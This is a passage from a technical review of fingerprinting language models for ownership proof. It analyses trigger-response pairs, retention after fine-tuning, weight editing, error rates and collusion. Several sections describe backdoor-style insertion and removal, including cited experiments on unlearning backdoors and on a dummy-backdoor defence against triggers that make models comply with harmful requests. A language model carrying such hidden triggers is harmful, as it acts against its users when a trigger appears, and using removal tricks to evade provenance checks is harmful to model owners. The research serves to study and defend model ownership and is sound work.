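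This is consistent with the 77% retention that Nasery and colleagues measured, because they checked only one token, while a single changed word anywhere in a longer response spoils an exact match. Six of the 18 runs also used Dolly itself for fine-tuning, so the later data may have included the keys with their ordinary answers. An owner could make the check less sensitive to changed words by comparing only the first few tokens, but the rest of the response would then add nothing to the proof.

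### ImF: hiding the fingerprint in a normal answer

Wu and colleagues designed ImF, short for implicit fingerprint, to make the key and response look like a normal exchange. They first generate the response with a language model, using a steganographic method, which hides a message in ordinary text, to encode the owner's identity in the choice of words. At each step, the method divides the possible next tokens into groups of roughly equal total probability and uses the next bits of the message to choose a group.

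Another model then writes a step-by-step prompt to suit the response. In one example, the prompt asks for a summary of about ten words and lists the points to cover, including fossil fuels, bleaching and a journal's request for anonymity. The response is a short sentence that covers them. The researchers revise a prompt if the target model's own answer comes too close to the intended response, and a person checks each finished pair. Since the prompt supplies most of the content, the response's exact wording serves as proof of the fingerprint.

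The steps make the pairs easier to learn. With them, all 15 models in the main experiment gave every response correctly before any later training, compared with an average of 82% of responses without them.

Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned 15 models, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on ten trigger-response pairs and fifty ordinary question-answer examples each. They then trained the models on all 52,000 Alpaca examples at a high learning rate. In a separate test, they simulated a host that adds an instruction telling the model to watch for fingerprint prompts and give sensible answers. The figures below are averages over the 15 models.

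| Ten pairs per model (Wu and colleagues) | FSR after fine-tuning | Lowest model | FSR with the host's instruction | FSR with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled key, hedgehog response | 98% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Natural question, unrelated short phrase | 75% | 10% | 99% | 55% |
| ImF | 92% | 70% | 100% | 90% |

The scrambled keys survived fine-tuning best, but the host's instruction disabled them in every model. Fine-tuning erased slightly more of the ImF pairs, but the instruction disabled almost none of them.

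The gap between ImF and the natural questions, which follow Russinovich and colleagues' method, may not generalise, because it comes entirely from the four Qwen models. On the other eleven models, both methods retained an average of 91% of their pairs. An answer that fits its question may protect a pair only in some models, or the natural questions may have worked poorly on Qwen for another reason. The experiment also used only one dataset for later training.

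### Choosing a handful of pairs

An owner with only one pair needs its match to be strong evidence, whereas an owner with thousands can combine weak matches. A Perinucleus response typically has a probability of about 1 in 170 in the original model, so one match is suggestive but not conclusive. A random response would be far stronger evidence, but the model would probably forget it if the key were in English. The 8.9% retention rate comes from a set of 1,024 pairs, though, so a single pair might do better. A random key would make the pair more durable, but it is conspicuous, and the host could defeat the fingerprint by blocking that one prompt.

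ImF comes closest to avoiding this choice, because its prompts look natural and its exact wording is hard to match by chance. It does take manual work, though, which is manageable for ten pairs but much less so for thousands. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that even if a natural key passes an input filter, the model's unusual confidence in the memorised answer can still expose the pair. They also note that pairs learned less confidently are forgotten sooner.

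Using ten pairs of the same design may not give much protection. When Wu and colleagues averaged each fingerprinted model equally with its clean counterpart, two of the 15 models lost all ten ImF pairs, while the rest kept at least eight. With each of the other two designs, four models lost all ten. An owner who can use only a few pairs might do better to combine random keys with natural ones, so that one filter or bad training run is less likely to remove them all. Each model in these experiments had pairs of only one design, so we can't tell from them how much a mixture would help.

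## Can the training method make up for a small number of pairs?

Better training can largely make up for a small number of pairs in helping a fingerprint survive fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues raised the average retention rate of their black-box fingerprint from 40% to 98%, mainly by changing how they trained the model, and they appear to have used fewer pairs. Later methods keep nearly all their pairs through ordinary fine-tuning, whether the set has ten or a thousand. However, better training can't give an owner spare pairs, and it often has drawbacks, such as a lower benchmark score or losing the ability to test a model without its weights.

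### A perfect score with the owner's weights put back

The F-Adapter, the secret component in Xu and colleagues' white-box method, is a linear map that acts on the embeddings of the key. Each token's embedding is a vector of $d$ numbers. Stack the vectors for the key's tokens as the rows of a matrix $E$. With the adapter attached, the rest of the model receives

$$E + EAB$$

instead of $E$. The matrix $A$ has $d$ rows and $d'$ columns, and $B$ has $d'$ rows and $d$ columns. Because $d'$ is much smaller than $d$, the adapter has few numbers to train. The inner weights stay frozen during insertion, so the published model differs from the original only in its embedding table.

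In the white-box test described earlier, a suspect with embedding table $\theta_E^U$ passes if the hybrid of that table, the adapter and the owner's inner weights $\theta_n$ gives the response to every key:

$$\mathcal{M}\big(\mathcal{A}(\theta_E^U;\,A,B)\cup\theta_n\big)(x_i)=y .$$

Only changes to the embedding table can make this test fail. In Llama 2 7B, the table holds about 131 million numbers, or 2% of the model, so a copier could retrain the other 98% without affecting the result. If the copier uses LoRA on the inner layers alone, the table doesn't change. The hybrid is then identical to the model the owner tested before release, so it is certain to pass.

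Full fine-tuning changes the embedding table, and most of the word pieces in Xu and colleagues' keys occurred in the later training data. Even so, all ten pairs survived in all 51 fine-tuned models, which came from 11 originals. The adapter alone doesn't explain this, because the scrambled keys mattered too. With the same adapter and the same kind of test, the common words "green idea nose" scored between 14% and 40% across the 11 models, and the bare word "FINGERPRINT" scored between 52% and 78%.

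It's also unclear how much of the fingerprint is in the published model. Without the adapter, the released models never gave the response to their own keys. Part of the association is therefore in the adapter, which the owner keeps and copiers can't damage, so the 100% score measures how well a small part of the model survives. Xu and colleagues showed that Llama 2's adapter doesn't produce the response with GPT-J's embeddings, but that test is easy to pass because GPT-J divides text into tokens differently. A harder test would pair the adapter with the embeddings of an unmarked Llama 2, and their table of control tests doesn't include it.

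### The same idea in a black-box test

Xu and colleagues' black-box variant trains all the weights and needs no adapter. Their early version did badly. Changing it to train on the response alone and to put the key in a longer decryption dialogue made insertion gentler and also had a large effect on the fingerprint's survival.

| Model (Xu and colleagues, full training) | Short key, average over five datasets | Dialogue key, Alpaca-GPT4 | Dialogue key, ShareGPT | Dialogue key, Dolly |
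|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amber 7B | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The 75% can't come from ten pairs, because under greedy decoding each pair either passes or fails, so ten pairs can score only multiples of 10%. Xu and colleagues don't say how many pairs this experiment used, but their other results suggest eight. At a temperature of 0.7, they sent each model the full set of keys ten times and averaged the scores. Eight keys would give 80 answers, so every average would be a multiple of 1.25%. The averages below 100% were 97.5%, 96.3%, 91.3% and 87.5%, which match 78, 77, 73 and 70 correct answers out of 80 after rounding. Ten keys would give 100 answers, so every average would be a whole percentage. If there were eight pairs, the Amber model lost two of them, and the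 other 11 models lost none.

So retention rose from 40% to 98%, although the set was probably smaller. Xu and colleagues also changed the ordinary examples they mixed in and used three of the five datasets, but those differences seem too small to explain such a large rise.

Xu and colleagues suggest that training on the response alone helps because the model doesn't learn to predict the key. If it must also predict the key, it learns which token follows the key's first token, then which follows the first two, and so on. Those short openings are more common in other text than the whole key, so later training is more likely to overwrite what the model learned about them. The response depends only on the complete key, which later data almost never contains. They also found that inserting the fingerprint with LoRA did less damage to ordinary performance, but fine-tuning erased the fingerprint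 more easily.

*FPEdit* reran the fingerprint, apparently also with eight pairs, and got weaker results when sampling answers at a temperature of 1. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, every answer was right after every kind of fine-tuning. On Llama 2 7B, the FSR was between 52.5% and 86.3% after full fine-tuning and between 32.5% and 65% after LoRA. The higher temperature probably explains some of the lower scores. Xu and colleagues' near-perfect scores are therefore probably close to the best an owner could expect from this method.

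### What regularisation costs

Regularisation also limits how firmly a model can learn the pairs, but owners can adjust its strength. Nasery and colleagues take a quarter of their training data from the original model's own text, and they pull the weights back after each update as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\tilde\theta + \lambda\,\theta_0 .$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the result of the update, $\theta_0$ is the original model, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The averaged weights are the ones that minimise

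$$\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2 ,$$

so at $\lambda = 0.75$, the pull back towards the original model is three times as strong as the pull towards the new weights.

Their experiment with 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B shows the downside of this by comparing natural English keys that have random responses with the same kind of keys that have Perinucleus responses, which are unlikely but sensible.

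| Response (Nasery and colleagues, 1,024 pairs) | Regularisation | Benchmark score | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | no | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Regularisation removes more pairs for each point it adds to the benchmark score when the pairs do little harm to begin with. For random responses, it added 12.3 points and cut the number of surviving pairs from about 408 to 91, a loss of about 26 pairs per point. For Perinucleus responses, whose pairs do little harm, it added only 3.1 points and removed about 206 pairs, or about 66 per point.

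The choice of response also mattered more than the choice of regularisation. Perinucleus pairs without any regularisation beat regularised random pairs on both measures.

Nasery and colleagues chose the strength of regularisation that gave the best benchmark score and didn't tune it for retention, so the 77% isn't a limit of the method. An owner who cares more about whether the fingerprints survive could choose a different strength.

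An owner with a handful of pairs probably needs much less regularisation than this. The weights can move by at most $\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ updates, which gave the earlier limit of a third of an update. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.25 would raise that limit ninefold, to three updates, and the model would have to memorise only ten pairs within it instead of 1,024. Since even English keys with random responses did serious damage only beyond 256 pairs, ten Perinucleus pairs should do far less damage.

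This is an inference, because nobody appears to have measured retention for ten such pairs at different strengths of regularisation. Small sets can also do damage. In Xu and colleagues' early full training, only ten pairs severely reduced performance, even with five ordinary examples added for each pair. *FPEdit* found substantial damage after ordinary fine-tuning on ten natural-language pairs. The reason may be that the responses in both cases had little to do with their keys. The cautious approach would be to insert the pairs with weak regularisation, run the benchmarks, and strengthen it only if the scores fall.

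It may also be better to restrict the model's answers than its weights. Russinovich and colleagues add a penalty when the fingerprinted model's probabilities on ordinary prompts differ from the original model's:

$$L = L_{\text{fp}} + L_{\text{KL}} .$$

The first term is the loss on the fingerprint pairs. The second measures how much the two models' predictions differ at each position in an ordinary answer, using only the five most likely tokens. The weights can then change by any amount as long as ordinary answers stay the same, which might let the model memorise the pairs more firmly. No study seems to have compared the two approaches on the same pairs.

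As a third option, Nasery and colleagues widened some of the model's layers and trained only the added weights on the fingerprint. With 0.1% more parameters, the benchmark score improved. They give no retention rate for this version, and a copier who noticed the unusual layer width might be able to remove the extra weights.

### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

Ordinary insertion trains a model to give the right response on the day of release, although the owner wants it to give that response after someone else has trained it. Nasery and colleagues' meta-learning method trains for the later goal directly. Each round has four steps:

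1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ to a temporary model $\hat\theta$.
2. Fine-tune the temporary model for several steps on unrelated data, as a copier might.
3. Compute the gradient of the fingerprint loss twice, once for the current model ($g$) and once for the temporary one ($\hat g$).
4. Update the current model with both gradients, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g - \beta\hat g$, and discard the temporary one.

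The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of each part of the update. The fourth step uses an approximate gradient. The temporary weights depend on the current ones, so an exact calculation would have to trace that dependence back through the simulated fine-tuning. For one step of fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$, the exact gradient is $(I-\eta H)\hat g$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss on the unrelated data. Nasery and colleagues drop the $\eta H$ term because calculating it through a whole run would take far too much computation. In effect, they assume that a small change to the current model would carry over unchanged to the fine-tuned one.

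The method helps because ordinary training barely changes a pair once the model gives the response a high probability. In the simplified calculation used earlier, each exposure raises the response's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the response's probability. Suppose $p$ is 0.99, but simulated fine-tuning would cut it to 0.60. The push is then 0.01 using the current model's gradient, and 0.40 using the gradient of the temporary model that simulated fine-tuning produces. The pair therefore keeps getting strong updates until it can withstand the simulated fine-tuning, while pairs that already withstand it get very small ones.

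With 1,024 Perinucleus pairs and no regularisation, meta-learning raised the retention rate from 97.1% to 99.3%, cutting the number of lost pairs from about 30 to 7. The benchmark score rose slightly, from 58.0 to 58.7. An owner of a single pair would benefit most from such a reduction, since losing that pair destroys the whole fingerprint. If the same rates held for a single pair, the chance of losing it would fall from about 1 in 34 to 1 in 143.

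Whether the benefits of meta-learning carry over is unknown, because Nasery and colleagues report the method only for 1,024 pairs and only without regularisation, where there was little room to improve. It would be more useful to add meta-learning to the regularised version and measure how much of the gap between 77% and 97.1% it closes. Simulating a short fine-tuning run during training may also not protect the pairs against a run thousands of times longer.

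Rehearsal also takes more computation. If the simulation runs for ten steps, each round needs twelve gradient calculations instead of one. This is practical with a few pairs, because insertion without rehearsal takes only minutes.

### Making variety out of ten questions

Russinovich and colleagues get more training data out of a small set by changing what surrounds each key. For a question $q$ with response $r$, they draw between two and five random tokens for each of two strings, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and train the model on

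$$s_1 \,\Vert\, q \,\Vert\, s_2 \,\Vert\, r ,$$

where the bars mean that one piece of text follows another. Only the response counts towards the loss. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, even the shortest padding allows more than $10^{20}$ versions of each question, so the supply is effectively unlimited.

The researchers also had GPT-4 write varied system prompts, the kind of instructions that hosts add, and put them before the questions. For base models, which haven't yet learned to follow such instructions, they instead put the questions into the chat formats of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3. A later developer is likely to use one of these formats or something similar.

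Padding could plausibly make a pair harder to forget. Fine-tuning slightly shifts how a model represents every prompt, including the key. A model that has learned the response for thousands of padded versions of the key may tolerate that shift better than one that has learned it for a single exact representation. Russinovich and colleagues write that padding greatly strengthens the fingerprint against fine-tuning, but the comparison in their main text removes the varied system prompts, not the padding, so it supports their claim about hosts' instructions better than their claim about fine-tuning. Other teams' versions of the method also collapsed after fine-tuning, as described earlier.

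The evidence on hosts' instructions is strong. Russinovich and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ten of Xu and colleagues' pairs. The fingerprint worked well with no system prompt or a standard one, but an instruction to be courteous cut the probability of the response to below 0.04, and other instructions cut it to below 0.0001. Adding many more pairs doesn't solve this problem. In Nasery and colleagues' tests, one set of system prompts cut the score to 55% with 1,024 pairs and to 54% with 4,096.

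Variety can also teach the model too general a lesson. Russinovich and colleagues also tested Nasery and colleagues' published code on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The fingerprints' success rate fell from 100% to below 10% when they told the model to answer in a particular style. An option that inserts the pairs in chat format raised the rate to about 90%, but the model then stopped reliably following system prompts on normal questions, apparently because it had learned to ignore instructions in general. Even with ordinary questions and answers in the training data, Russinovich and colleagues' own fingerprint responses still appear in answers to other questions, at a rate below 1%.

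None of this increases the budget. Ten questions with a thousand variants each still give the owner ten responses to check.

### Writing a pair into chosen weights

Owners can also insert pairs without fine-tuning. *FPEdit* writes ten natural-language pairs into a few layers by adapting knowledge editing, a technique for changing single facts in a model. One example pairs the key "MODEL OWNER" with the response "MICROSOFT".

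The method treats part of each layer as a lookup table. When the model reads a prompt, the layer produces a vector $k$ that represents it, and a weight matrix $W$ converts this into an output vector $v = Wk$. The method first finds $k_*$, the vector for the key. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the rest of the model give the desired response. Finally, it calculates a change $\Delta$ to $W$ so that $(W+\Delta)k_*$ comes close to $v_*$, while ordinary text and any pairs already in the model give the same outputs as before.

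To protect ordinary text, the method uses a matrix $P$ that removes the directions that such text occupies, which an editor can estimate from a large sample such as Wikipedia articles. If $K_p$ holds the vectors of the earlier fingerprint keys, the solution is

$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{T}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{T}P + k_*k_*^{T}P + I\big)^{-1}.$$

For the first pair, $K_p$ is empty and the formula simplifies. Let $s = k_*^{T}Pk_*$, which measures how much of the key's vector lies outside the directions of ordinary text. Then

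$$\Delta = \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{T}P}{1+s}, \qquad \Delta k_* = \frac{s}{1+s}\,(v_*-Wk_*).$$

If $s$ is 9, the edit makes 90% of the required change to the key's output. For ordinary text the change is zero, because $P$ removes its vector. The calculation takes under two minutes for ten pairs in Llama 2 7B.

This also suggests why later training might not erase the edit. Plain gradient descent changes $W$ only along the directions of the input vectors that the training text produces. If that text resembles the sample used to build $P$, the updates barely change $W$ along the directions that hold the edit. The argument is approximate because fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, and therefore $k_*$.

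The measured retention is excellent, but a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on natural-language pairs complicates the explanation.

| Method (*FPEdit*, average FSR over four models) | Before release | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing, natural pairs | 100% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, natural pairs | 72.8% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Xu and colleagues' fingerprint | 93.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |

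On average, later training didn't make the pairs inserted by ordinary fine-tuning less reliable. Their FSR was 72.8% before it and 74.3% after LoRA. (The 78.0% is less trustworthy, because its three Mistral scores are identical to those of Xu and colleagues' fingerprint and may have been copied by mistake.) These averages show that the fine-tuned pairs were already weak before later training, whereas *FPEdit* attributes their weakness to fragile memorisation. Weight editing did better mainly because the model learned every pair.

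That is still valuable with a small set, because the owner could be left with too few working answers if a quarter failed on the day of release. But the method works only with suitable keys. With scrambled keys like Xu and colleagues', the FSR before any later training was 6.9%, and with other random strings 7.0%. The formula doesn't predict this, because strange text should lie further outside the protected directions. Perhaps a single vector can't represent a long string of nonsense well enough to edit.

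The pairs are also less durable against other changes. When the researchers merged the fingerprinted Llama 2 7B with its clean chat version, 99% of responses survived at a ratio of 8 to 2, but only 58% at 7 to 3. A host's system prompt could stop the pairs from working too, which the main experiments don't test. Standard knowledge editing averages over many openings so that an edited fact works in any context, whereas *FPEdit* deliberately uses the key on its own, the opposite of Russinovich and colleagues' approach.

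### Inserting a pair without training on it

*Prompt2Fingerprint* reduces the training needed for each pair the most. A separate network, the generator, takes a description of one trigger and its response and outputs a set of LoRA matrices. The owner adds these matrices to the model to give it the fingerprint, so a single pair can work without the model ever training on it.

The generator is trained beforehand. The researchers give it many descriptions, attach the matrices it produces to a frozen language model, and measure that model's loss on the described trigger and on ordinary prompts. They then adjust only the generator. Its version of LoRA multiplies one of the two added matrices by a number that starts at zero, so the matrices don't disrupt the language model at the start of training. The generator learns to turn a description of a pair into a change in weights, and can then produce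 the weights for a new pair in a single pass.

This helps an owner who wants to give each of a thousand customers a differently marked copy without running a thousand training jobs. The fingerprints also lasted well in the small fine-tuning test described earlier.

The standard for success is also looser than in most of the other experiments. For each of 300 descriptions, the researchers compare the model's answer with the intended one using measures of text similarity, and count a success if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. An answer can pass without matching exactly, and up to about one in twenty fingerprints with no effect could pass by chance. These rates therefore can't be compared directly with *FPEdit*'s 98%, which counts only answers that begin with the exact response.

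Each description covers one trigger, so the owner still has only one pair. Adding the matrices for several descriptions to one model might provide backup pairs, but the generator learns to produce each set of matrices for an otherwise unmodified model, so the sets could interfere with one another.

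## How many surviving pairs does a proof of ownership need?

One surviving pair is enough if an unrelated model would almost never give the same response to the trigger. If the responses are short and natural, the owner needs several matches. Ten pairs will usually leave enough matches after ordinary fine-tuning, as long as the pairs don't all fail together. An owner needs hundreds of pairs only for repeated disputes or to give each recipient a differently marked copy.

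### Two kinds of error

An owner who checks a suspect model sends it $n$ keys and claims ownership if at least $m$ of them get the right response. A false claim happens when an unrelated model reaches $m$ by chance. A missed copy happens when a real copy has forgotten too many pairs to reach it. Let $p$ be the chance that an unrelated model gives the right response to one key, and $q$ the chance that a copy still does. If the keys succeed or fail independently,

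$$P(\text{false claim})=\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j},\qquad P(\text{missed copy})=\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{n}{j}q^j(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

Russinovich and colleagues send the ten questions of their Chain & Hash method and require two matches. They take $p$ to be 1 in 1,000, which is higher than the average they measured on any of their four models before fingerprinting. The chance of a false claim is then

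$$1-0.999^{10}-10(0.001)(0.999)^{9}\approx 4.5\times10^{-5},$$

or about 4.5 in 100,000. If a copy gives each response 90% of the time, the owner misses it about nine times in a billion.

A two-match rule makes the false-claim rate roughly proportional to $p^2$. Chain & Hash draws its responses from a list of 256 phrases. If a model always answered from that list, $p$ would be 1 in 256 and the false-claim rate would be 6.7 in 10,000, which is 15 times as high.

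An owner also cannot set $p$ to zero after testing some unrelated models and seeing no matches. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which derives a threshold for another kind of fingerprint, reports no false positives in calibration but still uses an upper limit above zero because the sample was finite. A common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on $p$ at $3/N$ after $N$ responses without a match. After 300 such responses, $p$ could still be 1%, and the two-of-ten rule would then produce false claims in 0.43% of tests. Lowering the limit on $p$ to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 responses without a match.

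The error rate also applies to each suspect separately, so an owner who scanned 10,000 unrelated models at an error rate of 4.5 in 100,000 would have a 36% chance of accusing at least one innocent developer.

*iSeal* (2025) instead sets its threshold at the score that is equally likely under the base model and the fingerprinted one. This minimises the total number of errors if copies and unrelated models are equally common. But most suspects are probably innocent, and a false public accusation may harm an owner more than a missed copy, so a formal claim should use a stricter threshold.

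A dishonest claimant is a harder problem than chance matches. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that somebody guessing all ten responses would succeed with a probability of $(1/256)^{10}$, but their rule requires only two correct responses. Suppose a claimant finds nine questions that someone else's model already answers with phrases from the list, then keeps changing the tenth. Because the hash covers the whole set, each change reassigns every response, and the claimant can check for matches without querying the model again. Getting two matches would take fewer than 2,000 changes on average, which a laptop could try in under a second.

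Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims by asking who can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model. This test wouldn't expose the forgery, because the forged matches would work on that version too. An honest owner can avoid this doubt by publishing a dated hash of the question set before releasing the model.

### What spare pairs buy

After fine-tuning, $q$ may be far below 90%. Suppose it is 0.4, the average for Xu and colleagues' early black-box fingerprint. A lone pair then survives 40% of the time. The chance that at least two of ten survive is

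$$1-0.6^{10}-10(0.4)(0.6)^9\approx 0.95.$$

The table extends the calculation to other rules, keeping $p$ at 1 in 1,000.

| Keys sent | Matches required | Copies recognised | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 16% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 52% | 6 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 95% | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 83% | 1.2 in 10,000,000 |
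| 20 | 3 | 99.6% | 1.1 in 1,000,000 |

An owner who moves from one pair to two and requires both to match will recognise fewer copies. If any two matches are enough, the owner needs four pairs to recognise more copies than with one. With ten pairs, the owner misses far fewer copies and makes far fewer false claims of ownership than with one.

Paraphrasing a model's answers can also eliminate the spare pairs, as fine-tuning does. When Russinovich and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every answer, only two of their ten fingerprints still matched, the minimum needed to claim ownership.

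Passing the test doesn't prove copying by itself. Under the two-of-ten rule in the table, a copy is about 21,000 times as likely to pass as an unrelated model. If one suspect in 1,000 is a copy, a pass makes the odds about 21 to 1 in favour of copying. An owner with other evidence, such as identical mistakes in both models, starts from better odds and needs fewer matches.

### When pairs fail together

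The 95% figure assumes that the pairs survive independently. If the ten pairs are either all kept or all lost, the owner recognises 40% of copies, the same as with one pair.

The truth could lie anywhere between these extremes. Let $Q$ be the survival rate that a particular fine-tuning run leaves behind, which varies from run to run. The chance of recognising a copy is the average over runs:

$$P(\text{recognised})=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}Q^j(1-Q)^{n-j}\right].$$

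Suppose half of all runs erase every pair, and the other half leave each pair an 80% chance of surviving. Average survival is still 40%, but ten pairs now pass the two-match test only 50% of the time, and a thousand pairs would do no better. Extra pairs help when damage varies from pair to pair, but not when a run erases everything. Wu and colleagues found something close to this pattern in their merging test, where most models kept nearly all their ImF pairs but two lost every one.

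Russinovich and colleagues argue that because their fingerprints are independent, the overall signal stays strong even if an adversary patches or overwrites some of them. Experiments on removing backdoors give reason to doubt this. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied models from three families. Each model had eight backdoors, and each backdoor had a different trigger made of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the language of the output, two changed its sentiment, two changed its letter case, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time, using 20 updates in which about 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by ordinary text.

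In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain this, because every backdoor survived a control run on similar text without triggers. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed the model's internal activity in much the same way as removing the other directly. The second backdoor kept working until the two changes were similar enough, then failed abruptly.

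The fixed sentences are the closest match to fingerprint responses, and they were the most resistant. Removing the other kinds of backdoor left them working almost perfectly on average in Llama 3.1 8B. The results for removing one fixed sentence and testing the other were uneven, so an owner can't use them to predict how much removing one fingerprint pair would weaken another.

The triggers' shared format may also have helped removal spread, since the model could have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. To check, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive sentiment with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one. Mixing formats may therefore give a set of keys partial protection.

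A copier may be able to remove a fingerprint without knowing any of its triggers. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used 200 examples to add a dummy backdoor to models that already contained an unknown one, then trained the dummy away with 200 more. Both backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell from between 55% and 93% to at most 7%. The method depends on the two backdoors having the same goal. A dummy that made the model begin with an insult didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

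Neither experiment used fingerprint pairs. The backdoors had to work across many prompts, while a fingerprint key has to work in only one. A copier who doesn't know the responses would struggle to build a matching dummy. Still, the experiments show that a model can lose several separately triggered behaviours at once.

Chance matches can be linked too. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) points out that unrelated models may agree on some fingerprint prompts because they share training data or have similar architectures. If any unrelated model that matched one key also matched the other nine, the false-claim rate for the two-of-ten rule would be 1 in 1,000 instead of 4.5 in 100,000. The risk is higher when every key has the same response, because an unrelated model that tends to give that response could match them all.

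### When one match could be luck

Nasery and colleagues' sensible but unlikely responses are easier to match by chance, up to $1/k$ of the time with $k$ candidates. The owner makes a separate draw for every key, so this limit holds independently for each one, even if unrelated models share the same habits. Using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its average, the researchers show that

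$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ false matches})\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{n}\Big(m-\frac{n}{k}\Big)^2\right)$$

when $m$ is above $n/k$.

With $k=3$, a single pair has up to a 1/3 chance of matching by luck. If all ten keys match, the formula gives a chance of $e^{-8.9}$, or 1.4 in 10,000. The exact worst case is $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1.7 in 100,000, so the formula overstates the chance by a factor of about eight. An owner can use the binomial formula with $p=1/k$ instead.

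Requiring all ten pairs to survive would be a mistake, though, because only 7% of copies would pass at the 77% retention rate that Nasery and colleagues measured. The table compares some alternatives, assuming that pairs survive independently.

| Candidates per response | Keys sent | Matches required | False claims, at most | Copies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 3 | 77% |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 7% |
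| 3 | 40 | 26 | 4.2 in 100,000 | 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 94% |

Drawing responses from ten candidates instead of three might make a small set sufficient, and benchmark scores stayed flat up to a width of about 10. However, the 77% comes from drawing among three candidates, and the less likely responses in a wider draw may not last as well.

These are worst cases. If unrelated models gave each response a 1.4% probability, the original model's average, requiring at least three matches out of ten would keep false claims to about 3 in 10,000.

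Nasery and colleagues also measured detection directly. They drew 1, 3, 5 or 10 keys from a set of 1,024 and tried them on six fingerprinted models and 14 public models from other lineages, using five ways of choosing tokens. One key couldn't identify every fingerprinted model, because some of the six were fine-tuned copies that had lost pairs. With ten keys, they found a good trade-off between recognising copies and avoiding false claims.

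This supports sending ten keys but doesn't show that inserting ten pairs is enough, because the keys came from a much larger set. Fourteen unrelated models are also too few to establish a very low error rate. Even if none had ever passed, the true share of unrelated models that would pass could be as high as 19%.

An owner can instead make a single match decisive by using a long random response. If the owner draws $L$ tokens at random from a vocabulary of $V$, an unrelated model matches them all with probability $V^{-L}$. For a vocabulary of 128,000, this probability is 1 in 128,000 for one token and about 1 in 16 billion for two. Even the one-token probability is already lower than the limit for ten out of ten sensible responses.

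A longer response makes false claims of ownership less likely, but the owner still misses the copy if the lone pair is lost. Random text is also easy to spot. Russinovich and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues' hedgehog response appeared three times in 10,000 outputs from an empty prompt, and more often when the prompt was "#". A copier could generate thousands of outputs, look for strange phrases and block them.

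### Keys that work only once

The calculations so far assume a single test, but a copier can block any key that a public dispute reveals.

Chain & Hash uses up its keys especially quickly. Because the hash covers all ten questions, an outsider can't verify any response without seeing the whole set. Each set of ten therefore lasts for only one public dispute, and an owner who expects five disputes needs five sets, or 50 pairs.

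Private checks reveal less, particularly if the host can't tell the keys from normal prompts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* suggests drawing a different subset of the fingerprints for each check. This exposes each key less often but creates no new keys. Two random draws of ten from a pool of 20 share five keys on average, and two draws with no overlap use up the pool.

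A copier might use the keys disclosed in a public dispute to weaken the secret ones, which could be worse than blocking the disclosed keys. Bouger and colleagues needed to know a trigger before they could train a model to ignore it, and a dispute would reveal several. In their experiments, this training also affected other backdoors, and the effect grew with the learning rate and with the share of training samples that contained the known trigger. It would therefore be sensible to give each reserve set a different format and different responses.

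### A different mark for each recipient

A developer who shares a model privately with several companies may want to know which of them leaked it. The developer can put a different selection of pairs into each copy, but the companies can collude by sending every prompt to all their copies. Where the answers differ, they know that something is unusual and can choose what to output.

To protect against $K$ colluders, Nasery and colleagues put each of $M$ pairs into each copy with probability $1/(2K)$. They assume that the colluders can't suppress a response that all their copies give, because nothing marks it as a fingerprint. When a leaked model appears, the owner counts how many of its fingerprint responses belong to each recipient's copy and accuses the recipient with the highest count.

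The difficulty is that all $K$ colluders share any given pair with a probability of only $(1/2K)^K$. For $N$ recipients and an acceptable failure rate of $\delta$, the researchers' proof needs at least $2K\ln(2N/\delta)$ shared pairs, and it plans for twice that number on average. For two or more colluders, this is enough:

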